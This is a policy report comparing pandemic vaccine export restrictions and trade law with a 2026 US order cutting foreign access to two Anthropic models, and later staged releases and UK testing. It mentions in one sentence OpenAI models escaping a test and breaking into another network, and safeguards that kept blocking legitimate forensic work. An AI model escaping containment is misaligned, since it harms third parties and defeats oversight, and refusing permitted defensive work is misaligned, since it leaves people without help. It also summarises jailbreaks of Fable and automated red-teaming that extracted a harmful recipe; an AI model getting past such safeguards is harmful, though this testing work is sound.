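CSL's preference for Australia caused only a small part of the American shortage. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that officials had led the public to expect 120 to 160 million doses in October 2009, but fewer than 17 million went out that month, mainly because most manufacturers got less vaccine virus than expected from the eggs they grew it in. By late December, anyone who wanted the vaccine could get it, but the wave of infections had passed and demand had dropped. Giving up 22 million doses did little harm by then, though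 American clinics could have used them in October.

POGO's *Flu Vaccine Shortage* (2009), a commentary from a government watchdog, had already discussed the possibility that foreign supplies would be shut off. It noted that in 2008 the health department had required vaccine companies to build factories in the United States as a condition of funding.

During Covid, Australia could again use its local manufacturer, CSL, which agreed to make about 50 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine in Melbourne under licence. The first doses became available in late March 2021, a few weeks after Italy blocked a shipment of the vaccine to Australia. Australia then had little reason to worry about European export licences for this vaccine.

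Australia still had to worry about having chosen the wrong vaccine. AstraZeneca's made up 80 per cent of the doses allocated to vaccination sites in the first 12 weeks, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Auditor general highlights vaccine rollout failures*. In April the government's medical advisers recommended Pfizer's vaccine for people under 50, because AstraZeneca's could in rare cases cause blood clots. The local factory protected Australia against foreign governments withholding AstraZeneca's vaccine, but Pfizer's had to come from abroad.

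Australia has since paid for more local capacity. According to its national audit office, ANAO, a ten-year agreement with CSL's subsidiary Seqirus for influenza vaccines and antivenoms costs just over A$1 billion. An agreement with Moderna, costing roughly A$1.5 to 3 billion, secured a plant for mRNA vaccines, the type Pfizer and Moderna made against Covid. Both companies may sell to other countries only if they can still meet their obligations to Australia. Foreign customers of either plant would come after Australia, much as the United States did in 2009.

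This kind of security is expensive. ANAO concluded that the government had not got the best long-term value from Seqirus. Under the Moderna agreement, Australia can order a suitable vaccine if the company develops one in a pandemic, but the two sides must still settle some important matters then, including the price.

### How EU members divided their doses

EU governments that had blocked mask shipments to one another in March 2020 shared vaccines a year later. They had agreed in advance to buy through the Commission and, in Article 7 of their agreement (quoted by IEU Monitoring), promised not to start their own advance purchases from the same manufacturers. They used population as the starting point for dividing the doses. In one allocation table for 200 million doses, released by the Dutch Ministry of Health, Malta got 226,938 and Spain about 20.9 million. Norway, which is outside the EU,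 got a share under the same formula.

EU members could decline part of their share of doses and leave it for others. The European Commission says they used this option to depart from the population-based formula under all six advance purchase agreements it had signed by then. Several poorer members turned down Pfizer doses in favour of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which was cheaper and easier to store. They ran short when AstraZeneca fell behind on deliveries.

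Agence Europe's *Distribution of 10 million doses of Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine divides Member States* (2021) relays figures then circulating on Twitter that show large differences between member states. Latvia had taken 41 per cent of its share of Pfizer doses, and Croatia and Bulgaria about 46 per cent each, while Denmark had ended up with 126 per cent and Germany with 111 per cent.

Pfizer's offer to bring forward 10 million doses to the second quarter gave the members a chance to correct some of this. Portugal, which then chaired their meetings, proposed setting aside about 3 million for the countries that had fallen furthest behind. After two days of argument, 19 members accepted a smaller share so that 2.85 million doses could go to Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia, according to Sight Magazine. Croatia's prime minister announced that his country would receive an extra 747,000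 doses. Agence Europe's *Vienna, Prague and Ljubljana refuse to show solidarity* reported that Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovenia kept their full share. Two weeks later Pfizer brought forward another 50 million doses, and the European Commission (2021) announced that members would divide them strictly by population.

The EU's joint vaccine purchasing is probably the best evidence from the pandemic that governments can keep a promise to share with allies during a shortage. Malta had no vaccine factory and very little leverage, but it had a right to a fixed share of whatever arrived. No member seems to have stopped Pfizer's Belgian plant from supplying the others. This is likely in part because the members had agreed how to divide the doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work or which countries would run short. They also shared a single contract, so a country that seized doses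 would have taken them from 26 partners it depended on for much else. The arrangement protected only its members and a few close neighbours.

### What trade law allowed

Nearly every country involved in these disputes belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), bans most export restrictions, but Article XI:2(a) exempts those "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food and other essential products. Sidley's *Export restrictions on medical supply amidst a pandemic* (2021) explains that a government cannot simply declare a shortage critical. WTO adjudicators would examine the facts at the time, and because the exception is temporary, it must eventually stop applying. India's halt would have been harder to defend in October 2021 than in April.

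GATT also has general exceptions in Article XX. One permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they are not a cover for protectionism or arbitrary discrimination. Another covers products in short supply, but it requires respect for the principle that all members are entitled to an equitable share of the world's supply. That requirement would have been the most useful rule for an ally waiting for vaccine, but an exporting government could avoid it by relying on Article XI:2(a), which doesn't include it.

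Article XIII allows a government to restrict exports to one country only if it similarly restricts exports to all others, according to ASIL's *Overview of Export Restrictions on COVID-19 Vaccines and their Components*. The exemptions that the United States and the EU gave their neighbours appear inconsistent with that rule.

The security exception in Article XXI lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that adjudicators can check whether such an emergency exists. The panel had in mind situations such as armed conflict or serious tension between states. A pandemic does not obviously qualify, though *Legality of export restrictions imposed during COVID-19 in international economic law* records that Namibia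 justified some of its Covid trade restrictions on national security grounds.

A hosted AI model is closer to a service than to a good, so the relevant treaty would probably be the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its Article XIV bis repeats the GATT security exception almost word for word. A government that cut off a service during a war or a state-backed cyberattack would have a stronger defence under that article than one that withheld vaccine in a pandemic would have had under GATT's Article XXI. It might not even need a defence, because GATS has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT. GATS mainly commits governments to letting foreign suppliers into their own markets, so a country that lost access to an American model would struggle to identify a commitment that the United States had broken.

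### Why nobody brought a case

No government appears to have brought a WTO case over a pandemic export restriction, and many would have expected to lose one. The trade agreement between Canada and the EU also prohibits export restrictions, with an exception for critical shortages similar to the WTO's. Steve Verheul, Canada's lead trade negotiator, thought the EU was "probably on solid ground" with its vaccine export licensing, according to Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine.

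Few countries that could have complained about export restrictions had imposed none themselves. According to *Export prohibitions and restrictions under Article XI:2(a) GATT 1994* (Zappel, 2021), 92 countries had introduced Covid-related export restrictions by 12 May 2020, and 97 had restrictions in force in late October 2021.

A complainant would also have had to prove that a restriction existed, which would have been hard with American priority contracts or India's unpublished instruction. The EU's licensing rules were public and so were easier to challenge, but they had stopped only one shipment.

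Even a strong case would have come too late, because WTO disputes usually take more than a year. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body had also lacked the members to hear cases because the United States was blocking appointments, so a government that lost could appeal and leave the case unresolved. A complainant that won could normally expect an order to change the measure in future, but no compensation for doses it had already missed. It would also have been suing a government whose goodwill it needed for the next shipment.

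Bown proposes an agreement among willing WTO members that would set binding limits on export restrictions for vaccines and their ingredients. Members would also share details of their supply chains with WTO staff and coordinate subsidies to increase production. The limits would rely on reciprocity, as most trade agreements do, so a country that blocked exports would risk losing access to others' supplies. Mutual dependence similarly restrained Britain and the EU in 2021, but without a treaty each side had to guess how far the other would go in restricting exports.

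### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries, so a rich ally could not count on receiving much.

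In return, manufacturers would get access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which they need to develop vaccines, much as Israel's supplier got data it wanted. Governments have yet to finish the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which is meant to set out the details.

Governments missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), the assembly of May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. Talks in September produced no consensus even on which pathogens the system should cover, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*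 (2026)). Governments now hope to adopt the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

No country has ratified the WHO Pandemic Agreement, because none can sign it yet. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, it opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts the agreement's annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so it is unlikely to bind any country before 2028.

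The United States would remain outside the agreement even then. CIDRAP News' *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that it took no part in the final negotiations. It left the WHO in January 2026. American manufacturers might still sign supply contracts with the WHO to get the pathogen samples, but the agreement would not oblige the US government to let them export their products.

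## The June 2026 order cutting foreign access to two Anthropic models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreigner, in any country, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and responded by switching both models off for every customer worldwide.

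The order lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. As in the vaccine disputes, a home government overrode its allies' arrangements with a supplier. This order, however, stopped allies from using models they already had access to, whereas the vaccine disputes were about doses that had not yet arrived.

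### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic unveiled an earlier version of Mythos in April but decided against a public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company set up Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including some in health care, power and water, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post.

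On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing members. Fable is the same model as Mythos with safety classifiers added. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these to block any request that might help with a cyberattack and, deliberately, many that are probably harmless. It expected people to find some ways past the classifiers, known as jailbreaks, and blocking the extra requests meant that a minor jailbreak would usually reach only harmless material. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much more serious because it would give any Fable user something close to Mythos. Nobody had found one by the end of June.

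| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A few Glasswing members |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of "trusted partners" | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
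| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models | No customers | The same US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public | The same US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

### How a single letter imposed a worldwide control

The Commerce Department makes ordinary export rules by publishing a proposal and collecting comments, which is slow. But its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can also privately inform one company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. As Rozenshtein explains, the requirement applies immediately, with no public rulemaking.

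Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) adds that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and that Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

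The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through a doctrine called deemed export. If a company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada. For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covers an engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

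The doctrine is also why Anthropic could not comply just by blocking access from other countries. Foreigners in the United States would still have had access, and the company could not reliably identify them.

The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so for four days allied governments had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of it. This made the order more secret than FEMA's published mask rule but less secret than India's unpublished instruction to the Serum Institute. Anthropic had a binding written order and announced it the same day, so its customers knew who had cut them off, but not what would persuade the department to relent.

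### Whether the order was legal

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

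Lawyers disagreed with the department mainly over whether using a model remotely is an export. A foreign user receives only the model's answers, not its weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

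Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department could reply. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The department could answer that access amounts to release because a patient user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do. But a determined engineer can also reverse-engineer an ordinary program's source code, and the regulations still say that giving a foreigner the program is not a deemed export.

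Rozenshtein also suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build equipment for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review objects that the letter was about the models themselves, and did not mention particular answers or specify which controlled items they would help anyone build.

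The order's breadth is a separate problem that matters more to allies. The military intelligence regulation applies to a defined set of countries, which doesn't include Britain or Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner. Four members of the House also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. If the department had to follow that process and didn't, only the narrower military intelligence ground could justify acting by private letter.

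Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible. It still seems weaker than the basis for the American vaccine priorities, which rested on powers Congress had clearly granted.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in a Washington federal court on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not regain the competitive position it lost while it lacked the best model. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

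In its complaint, Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). But it did not sue Anthropic, which could cite a government order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and other laws.

The department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which gave the company most of what it was asking for. No ruling appears to be public. Anthropic did not go to court over the order, although it was already suing the government in another dispute. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results by negotiating.

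That was probably the right choice for Anthropic, but it means that no court is known to have ruled on whether the department can do this. The legal doubts also did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, and the first known lawsuit came 11 days later, so a better legal argument would not have helped a foreign hospital that needed Fable 5 on 13 June.

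### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. It did not describe any particular incident.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a fuller account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, it imposed export controls as a last resort. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy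 Jassy, passed a researcher's finding to officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to reassure the administration in three phone calls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), but officials were unconvinced.

Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard but disputed that this was dangerous. The researchers had used Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak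 justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, because none can prevent every jailbreak.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it named the models, and the government has not published evidence to contradict it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. GMF reports that more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter within a week asking the government to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favours Anthropic's side of the argument about this particular jailbreak. If a Chinese model could already do the same things, cutting off British and German users of Fable did little to keep those capabilities from Chinese intelligence.

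The Washington Examiner also reported that the White House acted after suspicions arose that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 lacks Fable's filters, so foreign access to it would be a much better reason for alarm than a minor jailbreak of Fable. But the claim is thinly sourced. Sacks's public case was about the jailbreak, and neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a Chinese group. Even if the report is right, an intrusion would be a reason to check who was using Mythos, and would not obviously justify withdrawing Fable from the public.

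Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on models from other companies that had similar cyber abilities. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

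Britain and the EU lost access because the US government was worried about China and Russia, and perhaps because it was quarrelling with Anthropic, their supplier. None of these explanations involves a complaint against an ally, and nobody cited a shortage of computing power. Australia was in much the same position in March 2021, when Italy blocked its vaccine shipment because of a dispute with AstraZeneca.

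### The British request and the G7 talks

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked there for an exemption to restore British citizens' and companies' access to the two models, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. A Trump administration official told the Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" given the purpose of the restrictions.

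This remark came from one unnamed official and may not have been settled policy. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters about a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, and one said the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies".

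According to GMF, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI used a working lunch during the summit to urge the leaders to form an American-led coalition with binding rules for frontier AI, including rules on who gets access to advanced models. The European Commission had warned that the American controls "should not be discriminatory".

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of "trusted partners", all of them American. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

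This undermines the official's objection to a British exemption. The new terms allowed a British engineer at a listed American company to use Mythos 5, but not one defending the British power grid for a British employer. The department was evidently willing to let foreigners use the model if it trusted their employer. It could have applied the same test to a British agency or bank, but chose to start with American organisations.

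No G7 scheme seems to have been in place when the controls ended. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published on 2 July, mentions only attempts to negotiate one. It also warns that a scheme for selected countries would increase other countries' fears of a gap in cyber defences between those with access and those without.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency

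The EU had been trying since spring to get Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and within days Anthropic decided to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing as its first EU agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived less than two weeks later.

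The EU lost an offer of access, although several accounts say it lost access itself. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency could not yet use the model, and that the EU still had to set up a secure way of doing so. The order therefore interrupted no work at ENISA, but it did interrupt work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when Anthropic switched them off.

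ENISA and Anthropic kept the 18 June meeting they had planned before the order. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported that the discussions had shifted towards whether any secure access arrangement would let Anthropic honour its offer without breaking American rules.

On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and foreign partners. It no longer needed a licence to do this. The organisations abroad that had been using Mythos before 12 June were therefore still waiting on an understanding between Anthropic and Washington that was not public.

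ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that by then Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO, and that Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. OpenAI gave the agency its new model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of releasing it on 3 September.

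The American order explains only part of this delay. Anthropic and the Commission had also spent months negotiating what ENISA would be allowed to do with the model. The EU may have gained some leverage in August, when its obligations for makers of the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable and the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether this pressure produced the agreement.

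### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic got the controls lifted by changing Fable 5 and making promises about future models. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Allied customers therefore got back a slightly more restricted model.

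The letter of 30 June cites Anthropic's commitments as the basis for lifting the controls. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the company agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

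Anthropic published its own, more detailed version. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with testing. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also promised joint research teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

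None of the published commitments covers keeping allies connected. They may help allies indirectly, because a government that has tested a model beforehand is less likely to be surprised by it three days after release. But early testing had not prevented the June order. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours before it released Fable. The commitments also give Washington an earlier chance to ask for a delay or a smaller release, which would attract less attention than a shutdown. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 in this way on 26 June, at the government's request.

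Anthropic had strong reasons to accept these terms. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that investors would worry about a government that could turn off Anthropic's models at will. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of talks had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic called the result a constructive resolution and asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

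Anthropic also changed its privacy policy in June to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply with the order. This could make a future order worse for allies. The June shutdown cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and executives at companies such as Nvidia and Adobe protested. If Anthropic can identify foreign users next time, it can obey the same order by cutting off only them, and American customers will have much less reason to object.

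Some of the customers' own precautions could have the same effect. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals, which internal tools send requests to a frontier model, and whether they can block or reroute those requests. A multinational that does this will cope better with another order, and will also be able to keep its American staff working while its staff in Toronto or London lose access to the model.

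### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the department's order and asked for answers by 26 June, in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models that remained unrestricted, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement withdrawn, and who would decide.

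Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, after the controls had ended. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked nine questions, about the standards and legal powers it would use in future, which agencies would decide, how a company could appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. In one, they asked about cases where officials informally request changes to a model while threatening export controls. In another, they asked what the administration would do to avoid disrupting access for "allied and partner-nation users" who pose no security risk.

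The senators worried mainly that customers would turn to Chinese models. They wrote that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. They also described a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. That company still had access to American frontier models during the emergency, but their safeguards kept blocking the forensic work, so it had to use a Chinese model to investigate.

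The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It is unclear whether they received one.

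## Access limited by request: staged releases and the UK's testers

Thirteen days after the June order against Anthropic, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, at the White House's request. In September, US officials asked both companies to keep new models from the British government's AI testers, and reportedly dropped the request a few weeks later. They published no order in either case.

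### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose which partners get it early.

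The order does not authorise officials to create a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so an organisation that the government kept off a partner list could not use the order to sue. Officials are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The order does not mention allies. Trusted partners need not be American, but officials have no duty to consider foreign ones.

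An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry feared this would delay products or stop companies sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Cutting the window to 30 days reduced the risk to sharing with allies but did not remove it. If Britain's testers count as "other trusted partners", the order already puts them behind the US government.

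In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray described the review as voluntary in form but noted that it came with substantial government involvement, including the NSA's classified benchmarks.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The US government asked for a restricted release before that machinery existed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials were worried about the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

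OpenAI agreed to limit the release, CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. Company executives told reporters that the voluntary framework in the executive order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI was therefore following a request made without a published procedure.

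Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the June order, so it may have agreed to some restrictions even without the order. But the order can only have made refusal look riskier, because Anthropic's Fable was still switched off when OpenAI agreed.

American companies that were not on the list also had to wait, so the request did not single out allies. Some of Trump's supporters in the technology industry objected. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned that restricting access would endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Investors worried about valuations, and several said they would accept regulation if the government wrote the rules down.

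### Who chooses the trusted partners

Until the summer, Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chose the members of Daybreak, a similar programme for its own cybersecurity model. On 17 July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that both lists would now need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

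The White House denied that it provides "approvals for AI releases" and said that companies took part voluntarily. An official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. This may be literally true, since a company can ignore the government's opinion of a partner without breaking any law. But CNBC's account fits the government's earlier actions better than the denial does. In spring the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 70 more companies, and in late June the Commerce Department had decided which American organisations could regain access to it.

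CNBC's source said the White House would approve partners through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that it had launched three days earlier. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) says Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate cyber defences across critical infrastructure. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that it collects the flaws that government and industry find, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the repairs, but mostly cannot order a company to fix anything. The administration had not announced which agency would run it from day to day.

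The executive order covers the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections, and it does not put either in charge of the other. If the White House has combined them, an ally outside Gold Eagle could miss both the newest model and early warning of the flaws that model finds, many of which would be in software the ally also uses.

Companies had trouble finding out how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to settle the review process, which would cover only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear when, or whether, the White House would publish the details. A bank in Frankfurt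 that wanted to become a trusted partner would not have known what standard it had to meet.

### What the British institute does

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 to test leading AI systems before release, help developers make them safer, and inform British and allied policymakers about the risks. Developers give it access voluntarily.

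One of its teams tries to get models to do things their safeguards should prevent. When a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home, the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it gave them a recipe, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Other staff measure how well models can attack simulated computer networks. In April they found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

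The institute needs more access than an ordinary account provides for much of this work. Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards for the institute so that it can measure what the model can do without them. Testing before public release also gives the developer a chance to fix problems first. As recently as July, Anthropic included the institute's tests in its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.

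### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. The institute had not tested Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access (relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Ticong (2026) adds in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern in Whitehall.

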